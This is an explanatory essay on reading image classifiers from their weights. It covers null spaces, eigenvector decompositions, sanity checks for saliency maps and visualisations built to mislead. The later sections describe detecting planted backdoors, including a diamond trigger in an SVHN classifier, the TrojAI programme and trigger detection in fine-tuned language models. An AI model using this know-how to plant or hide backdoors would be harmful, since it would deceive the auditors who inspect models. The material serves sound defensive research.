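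At (1, 1, 0, 0), the slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 0.02. The slope with respect to x₃ is x₄ and the slope with respect to x₄ is x₃, so both are 0. The AGOP therefore concentrates on the first two inputs. The weights concentrate on the last two, because x₃x₄ has a coefficient 50 times as large and producing it takes larger weights. After a million training steps, the weight Gram matrix had a cosine similarity below 0.068 with the AGOP and of 0.994 with the matrix from the theorem.

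An analyst who relied on the weights here would conclude that the network mainly multiplies x₃ by x₄, which is true of the function but irrelevant to nearly every input. With the AGOP, they would correctly describe how the network behaves on the usual inputs but almost miss the larger term. The researchers chose the data to make the disagreement as large as possible, so the example doesn't show how often real classifiers behave this way. But it uses the type of layer that Pearce and colleagues recommend for reading weights, and a rule that matters on rare inputs is enough to cause the failure.

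The AGOP can mislead too, because it measures the effect of very small movements. Tansley and colleagues give the function

f(x, y) = (1/n) cos(n²x) + y

For n = 10, the first term is a fast ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.1 from y, but its slope is as steep as 10. If x is spread evenly between −π and π, the average squared slope is 50 along x and 1 along y. The AGOP therefore ranks x first, although y accounts for nearly all the variation in the output over any realistic range. A classifier could have similar ripples, for example if it overreacts to faint noise, and a ranking by AGOP would then exaggerate the ripples' importance.

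The scores can also be sensitive to a direction that has no effect on the label. For example, a direction that raises all ten digit scores by the same amount can have a large eigenvalue in the AGOP, but moving along it never changes which digit has the highest score.

### Directions that cannot affect the scores

The last layer of most image classifiers is a single matrix that turns a list of numbers, called the features, into class scores. Because no layers follow it, K is the identity matrix and the AGOP equals the weight Gram matrix, so the weights give the sensitivities exactly, regardless of the images or how the classifier was trained. A correlation of 1 in this layer would therefore not be evidence for the NFA.

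The most useful consequence concerns directions with a singular value of zero. These make up the null space of the matrix. If W is the final weight matrix, f now stands for the features and ν is any vector in the null space, then

W(f + ν) = Wf + Wν = Wf

The features can move any distance in some directions without changing the class scores. Such directions exist whenever a layer has more inputs than outputs. The four-pixel classifier from earlier has four inputs and three classes, so it has at least one. ResNet50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so at least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on its scores.

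Features cannot affect the output along a direction whose singular value is exactly zero, however widely they vary, whereas they can if the value is merely small. The same is true in earlier layers if the information cannot bypass the matrix through another path.

We cannot tell from the weights what these ignored directions represent. *Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in five classifiers trained on ImageNet. They take the features of an image and subtract the part in the null space. The classifier gives the original and modified features the same scores, so its last layer ignores any difference between them.

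To interpret the difference, the researchers train a linear map from each classifier's features to CLIP's image space, where they measure two things. The first is the angle between the original and modified features, which shows how much the apparent content has changed. The second is how far the features have moved toward or away from the name of the correct class. Ideally, a classifier would ignore a great deal, such as background and colour, but nothing that helps to identify the object.

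By this standard, the vision transformer DinoViT did best and ResNext101 did worst. ResNet50 also lost more information about the class than DinoViT, and the amount it lost varied more between classes. This means ResNet50's earlier layers had extracted information that would have helped identify the object, but its final layer did not use it. An analyst who found this information in the features might wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on it.

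Yadid and colleagues confirmed that, in practice, removing the null-space part barely changed the scores, while equally large changes in other directions altered them substantially. When they repeated the comparison with a different image-and-text model in place of CLIP, the classifiers ranked in the same order. The ranking is therefore less likely to be specific to CLIP, but any description of the ignored content still depends on how well the map translates one network's features into another's.

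The method can also add content that the classifier cannot detect. The researchers choose a text such as "an image of a jellyfish", find the change that would bring the image's features closest to that text in CLIP's space, and keep only the part of the change that lies in the null space. They can then move the features any distance in that direction without changing any class score. However, they edit the features directly, and the earlier layers may not produce the edited features from any photograph.

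## Does a recognisable pattern show that a feature is real?

A direction can affect the output and vary across real images even if the analyst describes it wrongly. Analysts usually draw the direction as a picture or list the words nearest to it, then name what they recognise. A recognisable result is some evidence for the description, since most directions in a space of 784 pixels look like static. But weights can come to resemble a digit for reasons that reveal little about how the network classifies.

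### Echoes of the average image

Suppose a linear classifier for the ten digits starts with every weight at zero, so it gives each class a probability of one tenth. If the digits are equally common, one step of gradient descent gives the class "5" these weights:

w₅ = (η/10) × (average 5 − average image)

where η is the step size. Drawn as a picture, they show a blurred 5, brightest where 5s have more ink than other digits. Anyone would recognise it, although the classifier has taken a single step.

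Quadratic scores behave similarly. If training adjusted the interaction matrix for 5s directly, the first step from zero would make it a multiple of M₅ − M, the second-moment matrix of the 5s minus that of all the images. Brightness is never negative, so the top eigenvector of a second-moment matrix usually resembles the average picture. For example, the two-pixel images (6, 4) and (4, 6) have a second-moment matrix with rows (26, 24) and (24, 26), and its top eigenvector points along their average, (5, 5). Subtracting M brings out the strokes that distinguish 5s, so a clean stroke could also just reflect the averages.

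A classifier may work by comparing pictures with averages, in which case the drawing is accurate. An analyst could find out how much the decomposition adds by computing the top eigenvectors of M₅ − M from the training images and comparing them with the classifier's. Pearce and colleagues do not report this comparison.

The drawings also depend on the kind of noise in the training images. Independent noise in every pixel produced digit-like eigenvectors, but noise in smooth patches did not remove the overfitting, and turning scattered pixels black or white reduced both accuracy and legibility. Independent noise probably works because it discourages large weights. If each pixel's noise has variance s², it adds s²|w|² to the variance of a linear score w·p. A weight on a pixel that is nearly always dark adds to this variance but helps little with classification, so training removes it, which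 is partly why the background of the drawing clears.

### Patterns that overlap

Because eigenvectors have to be at right angles, they can miss overlapping patterns altogether. Suppose a bilinear layer adds up the squared matches with two patterns, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8):

score = (a·p)² + (b·p)²

The interaction matrix has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and its eigenvectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). The first eigenvector is proportional to a + b and the second to a − b, so neither original pattern appears in the decomposition.

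If a and b were 1s with different slants, the top eigenvector would look like a blurred 1, and the second would show one slant in blue and the other in red. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg show a two-coloured drawing of this kind for the digit 1 in their workshop paper. That drawing may come from two overlapping patterns that the decomposition had to express as a sum and a difference.

The matrix can't show which pair of patterns is real, because many pairs give exactly the same score for every picture. An analyst could prefer a and b if real images tend to match one or the other, but checking that requires images. Pearce and colleagues expect the right-angle requirement to cause more trouble when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest decomposing the weights with sparse dictionary learning, which does not impose it.

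The same two patterns show how the mask for the digit 3 could stop looking like a 3. The picture (1, −0.75) activates a but not b, and it has a large negative value in the second pixel, where a has zero.

### Eigenvectors that can turn

When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn both eigenvectors.

| Interaction matrix | Eigenvalues | Eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
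| (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.00) | 1.01, 1.00 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| (1.005, 0.005) and (0.005, 1.005) | 1.01, 1.00 | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) |

For pictures of length one, the two matrices give scores that differ by at most about 0.007, or less than 1%. Yet an analyst would say the first matrix detects each pixel separately and the second detects brightness and contrast.

In two dimensions, the angle θ by which the eigenvectors turn follows from

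tan 2θ = 2e / g

where g is the gap between the eigenvalues and e is the off-diagonal entry that the change introduces between the eigenvectors. For the second and third positive eigenvalues of the digit 5, 0.11 and 0.10, an e of only 0.005 would turn both eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees, blending a stroke at the top of the digit with part of the bottom. The plane containing both eigenvectors is much more stable than either one, provided the other eigenvalues are well separated from these two. An analyst could therefore describe the plane instead of naming each drawing.

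### Randomising the network

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that mattered to a classifier's decision about one image, and they raised a similar worry. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right, which it can do only by memorising them. If a method gives nearly the same map in either case, the map can't be describing what the original network learned.

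Some popular methods failed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation did not change when the researchers randomised the weights, while plain gradients changed a great deal. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result on a network trained on ImageNet. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, although the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost at once. This method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image's outlines appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

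The equivalent for weight-space spectral analysis would be to repeat the decomposition on untrained networks and on networks trained with shuffled labels. The untrained control is easy to pass. The calculation uses no image, so no image's structure can appear in the eigenvectors, and in a fully connected network with independent random weights, the weights don't depend on pixel position. The eigenvectors should therefore look like static, as Adebayo and colleagues say the gradient of a random linear model does. Passing this control would show that training produced the pattern, which hardly anyone doubts.

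Shuffled labels provide a harder test. Each shuffled class is a random sample of all the digits, so M₅ − M is almost zero and any resemblance to a class average should disappear. But the network is still trained on images of handwriting, so its weights might still contain strokes. If they did, a clean stroke in an ordinary classifier's eigenvector would be evidence about the training images and not about how the network tells digits apart.

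A fair version would use the same architecture and weight decay for both networks and repeat the label shuffle several times. People who did not know which network each drawing came from could then try to name its class. But the noise that makes eigenvectors legible probably also makes random labels harder to memorise, so the researchers might have to train both networks without noise.

Pearce and colleagues ran neither control on their image classifiers. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow trained image classifiers on shuffled labels, but they measured accuracy and the statistics of the singular vectors, not whether anyone could recognise a pattern. Pearce and colleagues did use a random baseline in one language-model experiment. They compared the eigenvalues for a feature that responds to negations such as "not" with those of a random symmetric matrix whose entries had the same spread. Two of the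 feature's eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, were far larger in magnitude than the rest. The two directions are therefore unusually strong, but the comparison doesn't test their interpretation.

The randomisation tests have critics too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task, and reports that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks designed for the purpose. In one task, each picture contains several objects, and one network learns to label the digit while another learns to label the shape. The researchers compare both with a random network. This design would suit bilinear classifiers because two networks trained on the same pictures would have different correct explanations, and the analyst would know in advance what each should show. Casper's challenge, which relabelled MNIST images by a known rule, already provides some evidence of this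 kind.

Researchers still use these controls. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies layer-by-layer randomisation to the saliency maps of an image classifier. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, uses both randomised weights and deletion tests. It compares all its results with reference conditions instead of relying on inspection.

### Pictures built to activate a unit

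Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron or channel responds as strongly as possible. An eigenvector drawing is closely related. If the interaction matrix is written over pixels and its largest eigenvalue is positive, the matching eigenvector is the image of length one with the highest class score, allowing negative pixel values.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can have nothing to do with how the network processes photographs. They added a small classifier to Inception-V1, an ImageNet network, to detect whether the input was a photograph or a synthetic visualisation. It was right 99.5% of the time. They used it to make a unit respond to feathers in photographs and to doughnuts in everything else, so that the unit's visualisation showed a doughnut. Doing this to the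 whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their second trick, which is more relevant to reading weights, was to add filters to one layer of ResNet-50 with biases set so that no training image would activate them. The added filters made the visualisations of all 512 units in the layer nearly identical without changing accuracy. An analyst who decomposed those filters without their biases could find strong directions that do nothing on ordinary photographs.

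These networks had been deliberately modified to mislead, so the researchers also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They fed each class's visualisation back into the network and compared the activations with those from photographs. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third. A visualisation of a cat can therefore get a high "cat" score even though its activations in most layers differ from those of cat photographs.

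Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing where a function is highest and lowest isn't enough to predict its other values, even if the function is convex. This doesn't rule out reading bilinear layers, because once we know an eigenvector v and its eigenvalue λ, we can calculate λ(v·p)² for every picture p. But analysts rarely do this. If they instead look at the drawing and guess which real images will activate the eigenvector, they face the same uncertainty. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm an explanation, and they suggest building networks with enough structure to make the pictures reliable. Bilinear classifiers are one attempt at this.

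People do learn something from visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which participants used visualisations to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs would strongly activate a unit. Natural images that strongly activated the unit were more helpful than the visualisations.

Later work has made the pictures much easier to recognise. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) generated images whose internal activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising a unit's response. For ResNet50, CLIP correctly classified 66.6% of these pictures, compared with 6.7% for the standard method that Geirhos and colleagues tested and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people who did not know the class also described the *VITAL* pictures more accurately. The researchers point out that showing people the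 class name first, as many evaluations do, gives away the answer. The same objection applies to eigenvectors already labelled by digit.

The method needs reference photographs to achieve this improvement, so it can't be used without data. To visualise a class, it copies activation statistics from photographs of that class. A recognisable result is therefore partly built in, and is weaker evidence that the feature is real. In the second-to-last layer, the generated pictures fall among the real photographs of their class, but Görgün and colleagues do not report the layer-by-layer comparison in their main experiments.

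Familiar low-level patterns are also weak evidence, but for a different reason. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports that visualisations from the early layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, resemble those from older image classifiers, and takes this as support for the view that some simple features do not depend on the architecture. If so, edges may be real features of most vision networks, and finding one does little to explain how a particular classifier separates shirts from coats.

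### Coherent names in CLIP

CLIP's directions have names instead of drawings, and a list such as "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds" seems to leave little room for doubt. But COMP, the naming algorithm, favours related concepts by design. Each candidate's score is

match with the unexplained part + λ × average similarity to the chosen concepts

and Gentile and colleagues set λ to 0.3 for their examples. They measure interpretability by asking a language model to rate the coherence of each list from 1 to 5, so the algorithm is rewarded for part of what the judge is looking for.

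They do not report putting random vectors through COMP. A rough calculation suggests that a random vector could receive a coherent list too. The shared space has 768 dimensions. If N = 1.35 million concept vectors pointed in random directions, the best match for any given vector would have a cosine similarity of about

√(2 ln N / 768) ≈ 0.19

For the second choice, the best unrelated concept would again match the unexplained part at about 0.19. A near-synonym of the first choice, with a similarity of 0.8 to it, would barely match the unexplained part but would gain 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for coherence, so it would score higher. Real concept vectors are not random, so the actual numbers will differ, but the control would take little compute to run.

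Fidelity, the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from the named concepts, is a better guide. Gentile and colleagues report fidelity and coherence only in graphs, without exact figures. In the last layer, choosing the concepts most similar to a direction gives coherent lists but poor fidelity, while COMP without its coherence term gives good fidelity but incoherent lists. The full algorithm falls between the two, and the researchers say it has the best balance. Even with 50 concepts, no method reconstructs every direction perfectly, which they attribute to content that can't be put into words.

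One of their examples shows that a very coherent list of concepts can have low fidelity. The list is "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california", with weights that add up to 0.49. Each concept vector has length one, so the weighted sum can be no longer than 0.49. Because COMP chooses the weights by least squares, the sum's length is also its cosine similarity with the direction in the shared space. The five concepts therefore account for at most 24% of the direction's squared length.

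The names also describe only one sign of each singular vector. Reversing both vectors in a pair leaves the matrix unchanged, so v and −v are equally valid, but COMP would name them differently because it allows only positive amounts of each concept. If a head writes "red" when its input points one way along the reading direction, it writes the opposite when the input points the other way, and the list does not describe the second case.

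Gentile and colleagues also retrieved the photographs whose internal vectors lay closest to each direction, and a second model rated these as good matches for the names, especially in the last layer. However, the internal vectors include the output of every earlier layer, so red photographs could lie near a "red" direction even if this head had contributed nothing. More convincingly, replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on several datasets, so the named concepts retained most of the information in those vectors that classification needed.

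COMP's preference for coherence cannot explain all of the evidence. In one last-layer head, all five of the strongest pairs concern colours, on both the reading and the writing side. Other heads specialise in materials or letters. COMP names each vector separately, so its coherence term cannot create a theme that runs across all ten lists. Similar colour heads appear in smaller and larger versions of CLIP, and an activation-based method gives many of the same heads matching labels. The researchers chose which heads to display, but this is still good evidence that some heads specialise in a subject. It is weaker evidence that the individual directions are real, because if their singular values are nearly equal, the "orange" and "purple" directions could be replaced by other mixtures of colours.

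### Stability and known answers

Weight-space analysis has support beyond recognisable patterns. The top eigenvectors of separately trained digit classifiers have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, and researchers used a bilinear network to recover Casper's hidden target. Both results are stronger evidence than a recognisable pattern, because a direction produced by chance would fail both tests.

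But a pattern that only reflected the class average would be just as stable, since every run uses the same images. If each run's eigenvector combines one shared picture with a remainder unrelated to the other runs', a similarity of 0.85 between runs implies that each eigenvector has a similarity of about 0.92, the square root of 0.85, to the shared picture. That picture could be a learned stroke or the leading pattern in M₅ − M. More training runs would not help to tell these apart, but comparing the eigenvectors with the image averages would.

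The known-answer test avoids this problem because Casper's rule, not the digit classes, determined the labels. However, it doesn't cover rules with more than one part. In a harder version, the label would depend on whether a picture resembles either of two overlapping targets, such as a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the network learned to give equal weight to the squared match with each target, the eigenvectors would show the sum and difference of the targets, with eigenvalues in the ratio of four to one. The classifier could label every picture correctly, and truncating it to two eigenvectors would preserve its accuracy, but neither eigenvector, drawn as an image, would show either target.

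## What weights can show that test images do not

If a direction looks strong in a classifier's weights but deleting it changes nothing on the test images, the direction may be leftover structure that the classifier never uses, or the test set may lack the images that would activate it. Test accuracy is the same in both cases.

Suppose a classifier sees three pixels, x, y and a corner pixel t, each with brightness between 0 and 1, and its score for the digit 9 is (x − y)² + 4t². The eigenvalues of this score are 4 for the corner and 2 for the contrast between x and y. The corner is dark (t = 0) in every test image, so deleting the corner direction would not change the score of any test image, and a ranking by average contribution would put it last. But a fully bright corner adds 4 to the score, while x and y can add at most 1. If no other class scores above 4, brightening the corner of any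 picture can make the classifier label it a 9.

The analyst who reported the corner direction would be right about how the classifier would respond to a bright corner, even though the classifier does not use that direction on ordinary images. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether weights reveal this kind of hidden behaviour in a trained network by planting a backdoor in a house-number classifier and looking for it with tensor similarity.

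### Comparing two networks through their weights

Tensor similarity compares the polynomials that two networks compute, and not the matrices that store them. In the simplest case, one network's output is (a·p)(b·p) for a picture p, and the other's is (c·p)(d·p). Multiplying the matching entries of their symmetric interaction matrices and adding up the results gives

½ × [(a·c)(b·d) + (a·d)(b·c)]

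Suppose the first network has the row (1, 3) in W and (3, 1) in V, and the second has these rows swapped. Both compute 3x² + 10xy + 3y². Listed in order, their weights are (1, 3, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1, 3), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.6. The formula gives ½ × (36 + 100) = 68 for the pair and also 68 for each network compared with itself, so their similarity under the formula is 1.

The formula pairs the rows both ways, so it doesn't matter which matrix holds which row. Rescaling a and b in opposite directions makes no difference either. The full measure adds the trace term described earlier.

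For networks with several layers, the algorithm starts at the pixels and works upwards. At each layer, it builds a table of how strongly each output of one network overlaps with each output of the other, then uses this table in place of the dot products at the next layer. Reordering the neurons, or inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers, changes the intermediate tables but not the result for the class scores. The researchers can sum the result over all classes or look at a single class.

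In the three-pixel example, removing the 4t² term gives a clean version of the classifier. The clean and backdoored classifiers give the same scores on every test image, but their tensor similarity is only 0.66.

### A backdoor that clean images miss

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on about 73,000 SVHN images converted to greyscale. They then stamped a small black diamond in the upper-right corner of 10% of the training images, relabelled those images as 9, and continued training. The finished network labelled 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. Networks of the same design reached 83% to 85% on validation images in the researchers' other SVHN experiment, so an auditor would have little reason for suspicion.

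The researchers saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, before and after they introduced the backdoor, and measured the similarity of every pair. Their separation score is the average similarity of pairs from the same period minus the average similarity of pairs from different periods. A score of 0 means that the measure doesn't distinguish the two periods.

| What the researchers compared | Separation score |
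|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights, by cosine similarity | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all classes | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the trigger separate the two periods best, but only someone who already knows the trigger can use them. Of the other measures, tensor similarity for class 9 separates them best by a wide margin. The researchers knew that 9 was the target, but an auditor who didn't could calculate the similarity for all ten classes and look for one that stood out.

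When all the classes are included, tensor similarity has a smaller advantage over raw weights, at 0.24 against 0.15. Raw weights probably do fairly well here because the checkpoints come from one continuous run, so each neuron stays in the same position. They would be much worse for comparing two networks trained separately.

These scores come from one kind of trigger on one dataset. Any further training also changes the weights, so part of the separation might have appeared without a backdoor. The paper describes a control for this only in its second SVHN experiment.

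### Adding and removing a digit

In that experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and then added 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 one at a time, with 20 passes through the training images at each stage. In the control stage that followed, they trained it further on the same ten digits. They then removed the 9s, which made the network forget them, and put them back.

The correct grouping for class 9 is known in advance, because checkpoints from stages with 9s in the training set should resemble one another and differ from the rest. Tensor similarity for class 9 showed this pattern. It grouped the stage after the 9s were removed with the stages before they were added, and placed both at right angles to the stages that included 9s. The control stage stayed with the other stages that included 9s, so restarting training doesn't explain the shift. Comparisons of raw weights and of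 outputs showed the pattern much more weakly.

This is good evidence that the measure can trace a change to the right class, but not evidence of hidden behaviour, because a test set containing 9s would immediately reveal the forgetting.

The researchers also trained a second classifier from a different random start, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten. Subtracting the earlier version's polynomial from the later one's isolates what the network gained by learning 9s. They compared the first classifier's checkpoints with this difference, and the similarity again dropped when the 9s were removed and recovered when they were returned. The two networks must therefore have learned partly the same thing about 9s, because leftovers from different random starts would be unlikely to match in this way.

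### From detecting a change to finding its cause

An auditor can infer from a low similarity for class 9 that the class has changed, but not that a black diamond caused the change. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detection more thoroughly than attribution to particular components. They do not report a more direct test of weight-space spectral analysis, which would be to decompose the change in the class-9 interaction matrix and see whether a diamond appears among the top eigenvectors. Their measure also requires polynomial networks, which excludes most classifiers in use.

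Evidence from conventional image classifiers suggests that weights can show which components are responsible for a backdoor. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a small trigger can change a label only if some part of the network reacts to it very strongly. They calculated the largest singular value of each channel's weights, which limits how much the channel can amplify a change in its input. They then deleted every channel whose value was far above the average for its layer.

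They tested this on ResNet-18 networks with seven kinds of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the deletions cut the attacks' average success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.67 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy by about one point. Because deleting the channels that the backdoors depended on barely affected clean accuracy, an analyst who judged channels by that measure would have left the backdoor out of the explanation.

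The method looks for unusually large singular values within a layer, so here size was a good guide to what mattered. But the best cut-off was about three standard deviations above the average for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and about nine for VGG-16. The cut-off would be hard to choose without a known backdoor to test.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American research programme that held competitions over several years to detect planted backdoors. One weight-based test adds up each class's weights in the final layer. The target class tends to have an unusually large total because the model must assign pictures of every other class to it when the trigger is present. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison, but it was much less effective on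 large, complex models. It also gives only a probability that a backdoor exists. For proof, the report suggests following it with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the behaviour.

Two studies of language models help explain why reference models matter and why a trace in the weights can fall short of an explanation. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses singular vectors to flag suspicious prompts. In one test, it detected the backdoors in all five models when it used singular vectors of the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. When it used those of the finished weights alone, it still caught every triggered prompt for two of the models but only 7% for another, less than its false-alarm rate of about 10%. The researchers suspect that the main cause was noise left over from the random starting weights.

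*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes in the model's early layers act on it, relative to clean fine-tuned models. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested across two small language models, though an attacker who knows the method can evade it. When all the weights the method uses were restored to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The trigger was correctly identified from these weights, but the backdoor didn't need them to work, so it would be wrong to call them its mechanism.

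### Does a silent mechanism belong in the explanation?

Those who favour reading weights, including Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, argue that a mechanism is part of the network whether or not the test images activate it. The same argument applies to networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that several rules could solve perfectly. The networks were equally accurate on ordinary data but followed different rules on unfamiliar data. The researchers could use a network's attention patterns on ordinary data to predict which rule it would follow. These patterns are activations, so the result supports looking inside a network more than reading weights alone. Ablation also showed that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted, so a pattern that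 predicts a network's behaviour does not necessarily cause it.

Critics reply that most of the structure outside the data is never used. In their Transformer Circuits Thread study, Turner, Wu and Batson cite earlier work on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the features they linked were never active together. An explanation that lists every such connection would be enormous and mostly irrelevant. But Turner, Wu and Batson also say that large weights "reflect a real part of the model's forward pass" and are not inherently misleading.

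Olah and colleagues are also unsure whether interference weights matter. They call these weights essentially noise, but note a hypothesis that the weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. They think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. They suggest that explaining a whole network from its weights may depend on whether interference weights can be ignored.

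The critics are probably right that tensor similarity mostly reflects how classifiers behave on inputs that look like static. Two classifiers could therefore get a low score because they disagree about images no camera would take. Replacing the Gaussian inputs with real images would fix this, but it would also hide the backdoor, raising the similarity in the three-pixel example from 0.66 to 1.

It is risky to discard a direction just because the test images don't activate it. Truncating the interaction matrix removes the direction from the explanation but not from the network people use. Ignoring the direction is safe only if it is also deleted from that network, or if the network will never receive an input that activates it.

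Asking whether someone planted the mechanism doesn't help much either. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a network picks up by learning a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit one just like a planted backdoor. In most rounds of the competition, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misclassified as trojaned by at least half of the teams' detectors. Some of these models may have had natural trojans, though the researchers had not confirmed this.

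### Building the missing picture

A better test is to build an input that should activate the silent direction and see what happens. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, similarly says that an explanation that identifies a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled changes to the data, as well as on the examples used to find it.

A bilinear classifier's weights can be used to construct inputs for it. Pearce and colleagues built their masks with a pseudoinverse to avoid activating overlapping eigenvectors. If the chosen eigenvectors are the rows of a matrix, and none is a linear combination of the others, each column of the matrix's pseudoinverse is a pattern whose dot product is 1 with one eigenvector and 0 with the rest.

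The picture p also has to be possible. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the largest value of v·p is the sum of v's positive entries, which a picture reaches when it is white wherever v is positive and black wherever v is negative. The most negative value is the sum of the negative entries. For any v of length one, at least one of these sums has an absolute value of 0.5 or more, so limits on brightness alone never make a direction in pixel space unreachable. They might make a direction deeper in the network unreachable, because the earlier layers may be unable to produce the activations it requires.

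The analyst then adds the pattern to ordinary test images. The chosen direction should become active, and the class score should move by the predicted amount. A random pattern of the same strength and smoothness should have less effect, and deleting the direction from the weights should remove the effect. If the score doesn't move, another path may be cancelling the direction's contribution, and the explanation is wrong even for unusual inputs. If the effect survives the deletion, the direction only reflects the mechanism and doesn't produce the effect, as in Khilar's language models.

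If the direction passes, we still need to know whether such an input could reach the classifier in use, which is harder to establish. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a trade-off between two ways of finding images that activate a feature. Searching real images is limited by the size of the collection, while generating an image can produce something unlike any real picture.

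Even a thorough search can miss rare cases. If none of N randomly chosen images activates the direction, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3/N of all such images would. For a test set of 10,000, that is 0.03%, so a system that processes a million such images a day could still process up to about 300 a day that activate it.

How often an input occurs matters less if someone might supply it on purpose. A black diamond in one corner is easy to print and stick on a house number, and it works on almost any picture. A pattern that requires exact brightness values across the whole image would be hard to reproduce in front of a camera, but easy for an attacker to upload as a file. The same silent direction could therefore be harmless in a classifier that reads images from a sealed scanner and a serious fault in one that accepts pictures from the public.
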